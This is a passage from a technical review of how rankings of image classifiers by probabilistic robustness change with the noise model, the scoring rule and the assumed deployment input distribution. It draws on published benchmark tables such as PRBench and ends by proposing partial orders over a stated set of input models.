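For the three-region example, s is 0.99995. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, although they say the threshold should depend on the shifts one expects. That threshold is useless for rare failures, because s is then always close to 1. If b is 1% and a is one in a million, s is still 0.99, even though this way of producing a tie makes A's failures about 100 times as common and B's about 100 times as rare. The divergence averages over all inputs, so large changes in the probability of rare ones hardly affect it. The ratio b/a is a better guide for rare failures.

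In Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, the advice is to restrict the kinds of shift, since almost any finding breaks down if every shift is allowed. One option is to let the distribution of a single variable change while everything else stays the same given that variable. Suppose, for example, that the variable is the time of day:

| | Day | Night | Overall, with 5% of inputs at night |
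|---|---|---|---|
| I(A) | 0.1% | 3.0% | 0.245% |
| I(B) | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.290% |

A leads in the test, but B leads when more than about 9% of inputs come at night. If A had the lower violation probability both by day and by night, no change in the mix of day and night inputs could reverse the order. This is much weaker than requiring nested violation sets, and an analyst can check it with ordinary samples from each condition.

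Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, answer a version of this question for classifiers with two categories, such as fraud and no fraud. They let the frequencies of the two categories change, along with the costs of the two kinds of error. A classifier that catches more fraud and raises fewer false alarms than another costs less to use whatever the frequencies and costs. Otherwise, the better choice depends on those frequencies and costs. In one of their examples, legitimate cases outnumber fraud by five to one, and one classifier is best when a missed fraud costs the same as a false alarm, but another is best when it costs 25 times as much. Their method also identifies classifiers that are not the best under any combination of frequencies and costs, so a buyer can discard them without knowing the deployment conditions.

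These results hold only if the error rates within each category or condition stay fixed. If nights in deployment are foggier than nights in the test, A could do better than B in both columns of the test and still do worse in deployment.

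## How much do published rankings change with the input model and the scoring rule?

Several published tables score the same networks under more than one kind of noise, which helps show how often changing the input model reverses the order of real networks. The papers rarely calculate rank correlations between networks, but their tables contain the numbers needed to do so.

### A larger noise radius

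The earliest example comes from Webb and colleagues, who trained a network on MNIST digits with ordinary training for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). They then trained it for another 100 with a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter that makes networks resist perturbations. For each training image, the method computes a region that must contain every output a perturbation within a given radius could produce, and adjusts the weights to reduce the worst loss in that region. The radius rose from 0.01 to 0.1 over the first 50 epochs of this second stage, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Webb and colleagues saved the network at each epoch and used 50 test images to estimate the violation probability for some of the saved versions.

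During training for perturbations of 0.1, the median violation probability fell at radius 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 epochs. Someone choosing between the snapshot from epoch 20 and a later one would therefore pick the later one at radius 0.2, but could well pick the earlier one at 0.3. At 0.1, the network was already robust on most images before this training began, which left little to rank.

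The experiment is small, and the median does not reflect the least robust images, which would dominate an average. The Wong-Kolter method also produces certificates, proofs that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer. These could have given a second ranking of the snapshots, but the calculation ran out of memory at radii 0.2 and 0.3, and before epoch 32 even at 0.1.

PRBench allows a broader check. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, describe a version of it with 222 trained models, ten network designs and seven datasets. They test each network on 100 noisy copies of every image, at four radii. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 they compare ten training methods:

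- Standard training uses unaltered images.
- Noise training adds a random perturbation to each training image, and CVaR training concentrates on the most harmful of 20 random perturbations.
- PGD, TRADES, MART, ALP, CLP and KL-PGD are forms of adversarial training that differ mainly in the loss they minimize.
- AT-PR is a hybrid. It runs several attacks on each image and trains on the result that lies in the largest region of violations.

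The radius hardly changes the ranking here. Ranking the networks by probabilistic robustness under uniform noise gives nearly the same order at radius 0.03 as at 0.12, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.96. Only MART moves by more than one place, from fourth to sixth. The scores themselves can change a lot. The standard network's score falls from 97.64% to 47.07%, while AT-PR's falls only from 99.68% to 95.46%.

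### Uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise

Zhang and colleagues also vary the shape of the noise. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. For the same ResNet-18, they compare a standard network, a PGD-trained one, and three trained on noise, one each on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace. Three noise types and four radii give twelve rankings of these five networks. PGD training comes first in all twelve, uniform-noise training fourth and standard training last. Only the networks trained on Gaussian and Laplace noise swap places, so the correlation between any two rankings is at least 0.9.

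The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because all three noise types are pixel-by-pixel static. For the standard network, switching from uniform to Gaussian noise at radius 0.1 lowers the score from 61.65% to 44.20%. Keeping the noise uniform and increasing the radius to 0.12 has a similar effect, lowering the score to 47.07%. Switching between these noise types is more like increasing the strength of one disturbance than testing a different one.

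Even so, the shape of the noise reverses an order elsewhere in PRBench. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network with PGD at radius 0.3 and tested it at radii up to 0.45. These are its scores and those of the standard network at 0.45:

| Noise | Standard training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 83.45% | 97.78% |
| Gaussian | 92.47% | 90.42% |
| Laplace | 91.96% | 87.70% |

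PGD training beats standard training by 14 points under uniform noise but loses to it under the other two noise types. At radius 0.4, it still led under all three. The reversal occurs in very noisy images, well outside the radius used in training, so it is weak evidence about mild disturbances. But it shows that agreement among noise types on one dataset may not hold on another. PGD training also loses its lead in some cases on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Under Gaussian noise of radius 0.12, the PGD-trained ResNet-18 scores 95.51%, while the one trained on Gaussian noise scores 96.33%.

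### Random noise against an attacker

A much larger change is to replace random noise with an attacker. At radius 0.03, the two orders were close to opposite among the seven CIFAR-10 networks that keep some adversarial robustness. They also disagree at 0.1, where the gaps in probabilistic robustness are wider:

| Training method | AutoAttack score | Rank | Probabilistic robustness at 0.1 | Rank | d² |
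|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 49.05% | 1 | 96.29% | 5 | 16 |
| TRADES | 48.99% | 2 | 96.33% | 4 | 4 |
| ALP | 48.41% | 3 | 95.16% | 7 | 16 |
| MART | 46.94% | 4 | 95.92% | 6 | 4 |
| PGD | 46.34% | 5 | 96.59% | 2 | 9 |
| KL-PGD | 44.77% | 6 | 96.54% | 3 | 9 |
| AT-PR | 44.01% | 7 | 97.01% | 1 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 94, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 94/(7 × 48), or about −0.68.

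The correlation of −0.68 deserves little weight on its own, because a random order of seven networks would give a value that low or lower about one time in 18, and leaving out AT-PR weakens it to −0.49. The gaps in probabilistic robustness are also small, at 0.04 points between TRADES and CLP and 0.05 between PGD and KL-PGD. Zhang and colleagues appear to list the same TRADES network in two tables, with a clean accuracy of 83.34% in both. Its score at radius 0.08 is 97.74% in one table and 97.61% in the other, a difference as large as the gap between TRADES and CLP at that radius.

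The two columns also have different denominators, since only the AutoAttack score covers all test images. Dividing each AutoAttack score by clean accuracy removes this difference, but the correlation is still negative (−0.86), so the mismatch does not explain the sign.

Other networks give a different picture:

| Dataset | Network | Methods | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 7 | −0.68 |
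| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 7 | −0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 7 | −0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-Large | 5 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 7 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 7 | 0.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-19 | 7 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 6 | 0.93 |

An attack score can separate networks that have had this kind of training from the standard network. Among those networks, though, the score seems to have no stable relation to performance under noise, so it is not a dependable guide to which one performs best.

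The ranking can also change when the noise stays the same but the score combines images differently. Besides average probabilistic robustness, PRBench reports the share of images whose own probabilistic robustness is at least 99%. At radius 0.03, ranking the seven networks by this share instead of the average moves TRADES from fifth to second and PGD from a tie for second to fifth. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.72. The average counts every noisy copy that a network classifies correctly, while the share excludes an image if the network is right on only 98% of its copies. But the seven networks lie within 0.4 points of each other on both measures, so much of the movement may again be due to chance.

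### The worst distribution in a family

The worst-case score in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* is the lowest that any distribution in an admissible set Ω gives:

R(x) = inf over ω in Ω of P(the network labels x + δ correctly), where δ is random noise from ω.

Every distribution in Ω keeps the noise within the perturbation radius. If Ω contains every such distribution, it includes those that always produce one chosen perturbation, so R equals adversarial robustness. If Ω contains only uniform noise, R is ordinary probabilistic robustness. An Ω between these two extremes gives a score between the two.

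No one can search all distributions, so the paper searches only Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted combinations of K bell curves. The search has five steps.

1. Freeze the network under test and extract its internal features for a training image that it classifies correctly.
2. Use a small additional network to turn those features into the centres and spreads of the K bell curves. In the main experiments K is 7, and the weights of the curves depend on the image's correct label.
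3. Draw noise from the mixture at low resolution, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image, and squash it so that no pixel changes by more than the radius.
4. Adjust the additional network so that the noise reduces the lead of the correct label over its best rival. (Picking one curve at random gives no gradient to follow, so the training uses a blend of all K.)
5. After 50 epochs, draw noise from the learned distribution for the test images and count how often the network is still right.

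The enlargement makes neighbouring pixels change together, so the learned noise is blotchy, unlike static. This may be one reason networks rank differently under it. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 categories. At a radius of 16/255 (about 0.06), four networks with standard training score as follows, with ranks in brackets.

| Network | CIFAR-10, Gaussian | CIFAR-10, learned | Tiny ImageNet, Gaussian | Tiny ImageNet, learned |
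|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.28% (1) | 76.29% (3) | 92.26% (3) | 53.20% (4) |
| ResNet-50 | 92.42% (3) | 86.84% (1) | 92.09% (4) | 64.46% (1) |
| WideResNet-50 | 94.20% (2) | 81.32% (2) | 93.60% (1) | 59.88% (2) |
| VGG-16 | 89.08% (4) | 74.53% (4) | 93.07% (2) | 59.01% (3) |

On CIFAR-10, the networks rank in the same order under Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise, with ResNet-18 first. ResNet-18 is third under the learned noise. On Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 moves from last under Gaussian noise to first under the learned noise, but the four Gaussian scores are within 1.5 points of each other, and ResNet-50 is only 0.17 behind ResNet-18. The correlation between the Gaussian and learned orders is 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and −0.2 on Tiny ImageNet. Four networks are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

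The learned order may not reflect robustness alone, because the search does not find the true minimum. A network may score well because it is robust or because the search did badly on it. The paper's results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show that the search falls short. Noise that may depend on the image includes, as a special case, noise that ignores the image, so its minimum score cannot be higher. Yet the search reached 84.17% with image-dependent noise, 73.25% with image-independent noise and 64.88% with noise that depended only on the label. A version that skipped the enlargement step and optimized the pixels directly reached 36.92%, but its training was unstable and the paper leaves it out of the main comparison. The main score of 76.29% is therefore far above the lowest that a distribution within the same radius can produce.

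The results also depend on the choice of features. In the main comparison, each network supplied its own features, and ResNet-50 led ResNet-18 by more than 10 points. When all four networks shared one source of features, that lead shrank to between 0.4 and 4.1 points, depending on the source. ResNet-50 stayed first and VGG-16 last with every source, while the middle two sometimes swapped. This makes the new order on CIFAR-10 more credible than the size of the gaps between networks.

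The radius also has some effect. The learned order on CIFAR-10 is the same at 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, but on CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50 ranks last of four networks at 4/255 and first at 32/255.

### The same corruption for every network

Those reversals compare each network under its own worst case, so a cleaner test is to apply the same corruption to all of them. The conference slides for *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* include salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 scores higher than VGG-16 under Gaussian noise (95.28% to 89.08%) but lower under salt-and-pepper noise (83.63% to 84.90%).

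The full paper adds motion blur and JPEG compression, and reports accuracy under each corruption as a percentage of clean accuracy:

| Network | Gaussian | Salt-and-pepper | Motion blur | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.28 | 83.63 | 73.65 | 97.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.42 | 88.02 | 76.45 | 95.93 |
| WideResNet-50 | 94.20 | 88.98 | 77.30 | 96.13 |
| VGG-16 | 89.08 | 84.90 | 76.56 | 93.84 |
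| Correlation with Gaussian order | | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| Correlation with learned order | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

ResNet-18 is the best of the four networks under Gaussian noise and JPEG compression and the worst under salt-and-pepper noise and blur. It trails VGG-16 by only 1.3 points under salt-and-pepper noise, but its reversal with WideResNet-50 is clearer. WideResNet-50 trails ResNet-18 by 1.1 points under Gaussian noise and leads it by 5.4 under salt-and-pepper noise. All of these corruptions are at the mildest standard severity level, so the reversals do not depend on severe damage to the image.

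*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* argues that the learned score tracks vulnerability to such corruptions better than fixed noise does. There is little support for this in the order of these four networks. The learned order is more accurate than the Gaussian order for salt-and-pepper noise and blur, but much less accurate for JPEG compression, where the Gaussian order is exactly right.

### Noise that leans towards an attack

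Random noise and attacks are the two ends of a scale, and Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, measures what lies between them. An attack on an image yields a direction v in which a perturbation changes the answer. Rossolini draws random noise that leans towards v:

ξ = κv + z, where z is standard Gaussian noise.

The noise is then rescaled to a fixed size r. At κ = 0 the noise does not favor the direction of the attack, and as κ grows it concentrates around that direction. The directional risk is the share of these perturbations that make the network misclassify an image it originally classified correctly.

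Rossolini tested four networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with r = 8/255 and κ ≈ 20. The directions for the risks below came from an attack Rossolini designed, which searches for places where nearby perturbations also cause errors. PGD-20 is a strong 20-step attack, and FGSM is a weak single-step attack.

| Network | PGD-20 success | Directional risk | FGSM success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 100% | 8.2% | 70.1% |
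| WideResNet-101 | 99.9% | 13.1% | 83.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 17.8% | 90.9% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 23.4% | 96.2% |

A buyer with only the PGD-20 results would call the four networks equally bad, but their directional risks differ nearly threefold between the best and the worst. Directions from PGD-20 give the same order with much lower risks, between 1.9% and 3.6%. FGSM, an attack weak enough to fail sometimes, also gives that order, so a new measure may not be necessary to separate these networks.

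It is more doubtful that the leaning noise represents random noise. Rossolini sets κ to the fourth root of D, the number of input values, and regards this as conservative because the random part z has a length of about √D, or 388 for these images, which a push of 20 barely changes. In the direction v, however, the random part is a standard normal variable, so the push is 20 standard deviations, which undirected noise would never produce in practice. The direction also depends on the network, as the learned distribution did in the previous case. Rossolini compared the risk under this noise with the risk under undirected noise and found that the two rank images by fragility in a fairly similar order around this value of κ, though the agreement soon drops. That comparison ranks images within one network, so it does not establish that undirected noise would put the four networks in the same order.

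### Counting the images a network already gets wrong

PRBench excludes images that a network misclassifies before perturbation, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the CVaR method's code, which had included them. One of the principles they quote in support is that a misclassified image should have a robustness of zero. But a zero lowers the average, so it is not equivalent to excluding the image.

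Multiplying probabilistic robustness by clean accuracy gives those images a zero. The result is the share of all test images, with noise added, that the network gets right both before and after the perturbation. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 under uniform noise:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robustness at 0.03 | Product | Robustness at 0.1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 61.65% | 58.5% |
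| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 82.32% | 77.5% |
| Laplace noise | 93.61% | 99.45% | 93.1% | 91.97% | 86.1% |
| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 99.63% | 87.2% | 96.54% | 84.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 99.68% | 86.1% | 97.01% | 83.8% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 96.59% | 81.0% |

At radius 0.03, the PGD-trained network is more robust than the standard one but classifies fewer noisy images correctly, 83.5% compared with 92.6%. It prevents about two violations per hundred correctly classified images but makes 11 more mistakes per hundred unaltered images. At radius 0.1, noise reduces the standard network's accuracy to 58.5%, while the PGD-trained network classifies 81.0% of noisy images correctly.

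Across the ten training methods compared earlier, the correlation between the ranking by robustness and the ranking by product is −0.32 at radius 0.03 and 0.92 at radius 0.1. Counting clean errors changes the ranking most when the noise is mild, because violations are then rare and clean errors make up most of the total.

This matters for the hypothesis that training separately for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use. Among the networks in the table, Laplace-noise training beats all three attack-based methods at both radii when clean errors are counted. KL-PGD overtakes it only at 0.12, by 82.9% to 79.0%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that methods aimed at random noise keep higher clean accuracy. They also publish a combined score in which adversarial training ranks highest. The score rescales seven measures, including clean accuracy, both kinds of robustness and training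 time, and adds them with equal weights. This sum can be useful for an overview, but it is not a failure rate, and the ranking it produces depends on the weights.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* reports an extreme case. Of its three adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50 has the best learned-noise score, 94.28%, compared with 89.54% for ResNet-18 and 85.88% for ResNet-50, but its clean accuracy is only 21.10%. Multiplying each score by the network's clean accuracy moves WideResNet-50 from first to last, at 19.9%, compared with 44.2% for ResNet-18 and 44.8% for ResNet-50.

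Some reversals remain even when clean errors are counted. For ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the products are 83.6% and 82.2% under Gaussian noise, and 73.4% and 78.3% under salt-and-pepper noise. ResNet-18 still leads under Gaussian noise and VGG-16 under salt-and-pepper noise, where VGG-16's lead grows from 1.3 points to about 5.

The product can be lower than the accuracy on noisy images because it ignores images that the network gets wrong at first and right after the perturbation. On CIFAR-100, for example, the paper reports that the WideResNet-50 with 21.10% clean accuracy has an accuracy under Gaussian noise equal to 100.11% of its clean accuracy, so the noise corrected slightly more answers than it spoiled. For PRBench, the product is therefore a lower bound on noisy accuracy. The product also counts every mistake equally.

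Finally, the product assumes that every input carries noise of the chosen radius. Suppose instead that a share w of inputs carries uniform noise of radius 0.1 and the rest are clean. The standard network then classifies 94.85 − 36.4w percent of inputs correctly, and the PGD-trained network 83.83 − 2.9w percent. The two are equally accurate when w is about 0.33, so a buyer who expects a smaller share of noisy inputs should prefer the standard network, even though its probabilistic robustness at that radius is 35 points lower.

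## How can an input model be chosen and justified?

The choice between the standard and the PGD-trained network came down to a number that no benchmark supplies, the share of inputs that carry noise. An analyst who wants a ranking to hold in use needs some reason to prefer one input model to another. For a score of a whole network, the input model has two layers:

I = E[P(X′ is a violation)], where X is a random input from D and X′ is a random perturbation of it from p(· | X).

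D is the distribution of whole inputs, such as the photographs that reach the network, and p(· | X) is the distribution of changes to each input X. PRBench, for example, gives equal weight to every test image that the network classifies correctly, then adds noise to each one. The two distributions need separate justifications, because a good argument for one provides little support for the other.

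### Uniform noise in a ball

The conventional input model is pixel noise within a fixed radius. Of the 15 entries in Zhao's table of evaluation methods, 12 use it, two use changes such as rotation, and one alters the characters in a text. The reasons for using uniform noise are mostly practical. Anyone can reproduce the test from the radius alone, results from different groups are comparable, and a developer cannot choose a distribution that favors a particular network.

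One objection to uniform noise within a fixed radius is that it isn't based on how the network is used. Another is that its samples vary little in strength. For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that the noise changes all 3,072 input values by at most half the radius is 1 in 2³⁰⁷², and nearly every sample has almost the same overall strength. An analyst who expects a mixture of mild and severe noise has to draw the radius at random as well.

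### Operational profiles

Software engineers have long faced the same problem, because a program's reliability depends on what its users do with it. Their answer is the operational profile, a distribution that describes how often each input occurs in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, trace the idea to work by John Musa in 1993 and apply it to neural networks. Their target is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input:

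λ = ∫ 1{the network misclassifies x} Op(x) dx.

This is the violation probability when the input model is the operational profile Op and the property is "the answer is correct", so ordinary mistakes count as violations. The method has four steps.

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same true label.
2. Estimate the probability Op_i of each cell by smoothing a sample of operational inputs, which need no labels.
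3. Estimate λ_i, the share of inputs in the cell that the network gets wrong, by drawing random inputs from the cell. If errors are rare, use splitting.
4. Add up the results: λ = Σ Op_i λ_i.

Here is an invented example with three very large cells, for two networks that read road signs:

| Cell | Share of use | A fails | B fails | Contribution to λ(A) | Contribution to λ(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
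| Clear weather | 90% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0.18% |
| Rain | 9% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Snow | 1% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 0.10% | 0.04% |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.28% | 0.31% |

A ranks ahead of B, but if the three cells had equal weights, B would rank ahead, with a failure rate of 1.7% compared with 3.7% for A.

Whether A or B ranks higher depends on the share of snow, the rarest cell. B overtakes A if snow makes up more than about 1.5% of use instead of 1%, with rain still at 9%. Telling 1% from 1.5% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,600 independent operational inputs, and a thousand frames from one snowy afternoon are far from independent. The failure rates are easier to estimate, since a tester can photograph as many snowy signs as the budget allows. Estimating the shares and failure rates separately also helps with drift. When a fleet moves to a colder region, the analyst can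 change the shares and recompute λ without rerunning the tests, provided that the failure rate within each cell stays the same. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest re-estimating the profile during operation and using a detector for sudden changes.

Zhao and colleagues' main worked case uses points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells. The network's test error is 1.8%. Its average failure rate is 0.30% if all cells count equally and 0.49% under the estimated profile. The second rate is higher because the errors cluster in an area where inputs are common. Many cells contain no data, so Zhao and colleagues estimate their true labels by a majority vote of the network's own answers. This is a serious weakness for a ranking, because a network that gives the same wrong answer throughout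 an empty cell gets a perfect score there. They acknowledge that the vote rests on a strong assumption and suggest paying people to label such regions.

For images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 numbers (MNIST) or 16 (CIFAR-10) with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild images from a short code, and estimate the profile in the compressed space. They then test only the most common cells. On MNIST, the failure rate is 10.7% with equal weights and 3.7% with the profile. On CIFAR-10, the rates are nearly the same, 23.8% and 23.4%. These profiles come from the benchmark datasets, so they describe how often each kind of digit or photograph appears in a research collection, not in a deployment.

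Dong and colleagues replace the most common cells with a random sample of images from the dataset and weight each image by its estimated density. This appears to count common inputs twice. If the dataset already reflects use, as the method assumes, common inputs turn up more often in the sample and also receive more weight. If there were only two kinds of input, one nine times as common as the other, the rarer kind would make up 10% of use but have only about 1% of the total weight. The unweighted average, which Dong and colleagues present as the result for a flat profile, would then be the better estimate of λ.

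Case studies by Dong and colleagues show why ordinary mistakes belong in the score. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate of a simulated underwater vehicle. But on a real ground robot that reads traffic signs, adversarial training reduced average precision (a standard measure of detection quality) from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the researchers warn that a loss of that size can make the robot less reliable overall.

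The operational profile settles only the outer layer, D. Inside each cell, both papers go back to uniform noise.

### Sampling whole inputs directly

An analyst who can draw inputs from D does not need to estimate its density. For a chatbot, this could mean replaying real user conversations. *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to certify a network as a whole. For each input, the method records the network's confidence in its answer and the distance to the nearest perturbation that changes the answer, which comes from a verifier or an attack. If no sampled input with confidence of at least κ changes its label within distance ρ, then, with high probability, the share of such confident inputs in D that do is below ε/p_min, where p_min is a lower limit on how common confident inputs are. The required sample size depends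 on ε and on how high that probability must be, but not on the number of pixels or categories.

That is an advance over cells, whose number grows rapidly with dimension. However, the guarantee covers stability, not correctness, and if the distances come from an attack, the guarantee covers only the violations that the attack can find. It also applies to the distribution the sample came from. Blohm and colleagues show that it extends to another distribution if the analyst can quantify the difference in total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. A gap of five percentage points would far outweigh an ε of 0.1%.

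Mangal and colleagues take both layers from D, so they need no separate noise distribution. They draw pairs of inputs at random, consider only pairs within a distance δ of each other, and ask how often the outputs differ by more than k times the distance between the inputs. But two independent photographs are almost never that close pixel by pixel, so for images the analyst would need a generative model to supply the pairs, and would have to justify that model instead.

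### Functional and physical perturbations

*PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) argues that colour shifts and geometric changes, which it calls functional perturbations, are more common in practice than pixel noise. The analyst picks a transformation with a few parameters, such as an angle, and a distribution for those parameters. The test gives a statistical guarantee on how often the transformed inputs make the network fail.

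A few parameters are much easier to get right than thousands of pixels. When Gaussian noise on 3,072 input values was 10% too strong, the divergence between the assumed and true distributions was about 26 nats. The same 10% error in the spread of a single camera angle gives 0.0085 nats, so the ranking can tolerate it far better. Parameters can also be measured. An engineer can photograph a fixed scene many times and estimate the sensor's noise from the variation between frames, or log the angles at which installers mount the camera. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* mentions a harder case, medical scanners that vary from hospital to hospital. There, the analyst would need to measure the noise of a sample of scanners, not just one.

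Researchers often pick the ranges by judgement. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues use rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, scaling between 0.9 and 1.1, crops of up to four pixels, and mirror images. These are plausible, but mirroring would not suit a network that reads text. Real conditions also occur in combination. Rain at night, for example, brings blur, glare and darkness, and a test that varies one parameter at a time will miss their combined effect. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend describe the result as the probability of failure after deployment, which is right only if the parameters have the same distribution in deployment and the transformation accurately imitates the physical effect.

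### Between the average and the worst case

Another response to doubt about the input model is to keep it but give more weight to the perturbations that hurt most. Rice and colleagues do this with a number q. If ℓ(x + δ) is the network's loss on a perturbed input (a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label), their score for one image is

(E[ℓ(x + δ)^q])^(1/q), where δ is random noise from p.

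At q = 1 this is the average loss. As q grows, large losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst one counts. Random sampling seldom finds the large losses, so for high q they use a sampler that follows the gradient. On CIFAR-10 with noise of radius 0.03, they report these losses (lower is better):

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
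| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network ranks last at q = 1, second at q = 10 and first from q = 100 on. The input model is the same in the first four columns, so the change in order there comes only from q.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object that q is hard to choose or interpret because it has no clear relation to any robustness property. They prefer to set a tolerance ρ and score a network on each image by the smallest loss u that it exceeds on at most a share ρ of perturbations. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the network's overall score is the share of images on which more than a share ρ of perturbations cause an error. PRBench similarly counts the images with at least 99% robustness, which corresponds to ρ = 1%. The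 tolerance has a plain meaning, but Mu and Lim object that it is one more parameter to justify.

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that Zhao also lists, averages the loss over the worst share α of perturbations. Let I(x) be the violation probability for image x. If every violation has a loss of 1, the score for that image is min(1, I(x)/α).

These measures can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose network A fails on 0.1% of the noisy copies of every image, while network B fails on half the noisy copies of one image in 100 and on none of the copies of the other images.

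| Score, averaged over images | A | B | Safer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 0.001 | 0.005 | A |
| Rice and colleagues' score, q = 10 | 0.50 | 0.009 | B |
| Share of images with I(x) above 1% | 0 | 0.01 | A |
| Conditional value at risk, α = 1% | 0.10 | 0.01 | B |

If every failure does the same damage and p is right, the measure in the first row tracks harm and the others are unnecessary. The best argument for a tail measure is that p may be wrong. Conditional value at risk equals the highest violation probability that any distribution can produce without making some perturbation more than 1/α times as common as it is under p. Setting α to 1% therefore guards against perturbations being up to 100 times as common as the analyst assumed. This gives α a meaning that engineers can debate, which q lacks. But the result still depends on p, and it excludes perturbations to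 which p assigns zero probability.

### How much justification is feasible?

Zhao and colleagues write that the distribution within a cell "requires justification in safety cases", the structured arguments that developers submit to show that a system is safe enough. They expect uniform noise to be adequate for most small cells, but they want the assessor to justify this for each application. Wang, Webb and Rainforth are less strict in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. They write that an accurate model of the perturbations is typically infeasible, so the distribution should instead reflect the kinds of perturbation the network is meant to resist. In their view, it matters most that every perturbation of concern has some probability.

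This is sensible advice for training, and there is evidence for it. On MNIST, a network trained with noise from a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, did decently under uniform noise. Ranking is more demanding because, even if both networks improve under broad coverage, which one comes out ahead depends on how much probability each perturbation gets, as the snow example showed. Showing that a failure rate lies below a legal limit also requires measured frequencies. Zhao and colleagues seem right that a safety claim needs these measurements, but Wang and colleagues also seem right that analysts can usually specify only the "perturbations we care about".

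If a buyer only has to choose between networks, it is enough to justify a set of input models that probably contains the true one, or one close to it, and to check which comparisons between networks hold under every model in the set.

### Reporting a partial order

Let 𝒫 be a stated set of input models. A ranks above B if I(A) ≤ I(B) under every p in 𝒫, with strict inequality for at least one. If neither network ranks above the other, the pair is unranked, so the result is a partial order. Because I is an average over inputs, a network with the lower I under each of several input models also has the lower I under every mixture of them. Testing two noise levels therefore covers any mixture of the two.

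*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* has figures that show how this works. They give the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks, counting ordinary mistakes, under uniform noise. (The radii here are on the scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.)

| Training | No noise | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% |
| Noise of radius 0.03 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% |
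| Noise of radius 0.1 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% |
| PGD, radius 0.03 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% |

If 𝒫 consists of the two noisy columns, only two of the six pairs of networks can be ordered. Training with mild noise beats standard training in both columns, and training with strong noise ties with PGD in one and beats it in the other. The other four pairs reverse between the columns. The two ordered pairs are enough to rule out standard training and PGD. The choice between the remaining two networks depends only on the share of inputs with the stronger noise. The network trained on strong noise is more accurate if that share is above about 24%, and the one trained on mild noise is more accurate if it is below. A buyer may well know whether the share is above or below 24% without knowing much else about the input model.

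Adding the noise-free column to 𝒫 leaves both pairs unranked, because in that column standard training leads mild-noise training by 0.7 points and PGD leads strong-noise training by 0.2, a gap that could be due to chance. A careful report would therefore rank a pair only when the differences are larger than their sampling error, and would give the size of any reversal beside each pair it leaves unranked.

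The analyst still has to choose 𝒫, which is a weakness. A narrow set ranks nearly every pair of networks, but the ranking may be wrong in deployment. If 𝒫 includes every distribution, only pairs with nested violation sets can be ranked. A developer could also leave out the one condition in which its network does worse. Fixing 𝒫 before testing the networks would prevent that, and a reader who thinks a condition is missing can add it and check which pairs can still be ranked.

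## Does robustness to artificial perturbations predict accuracy on natural images?

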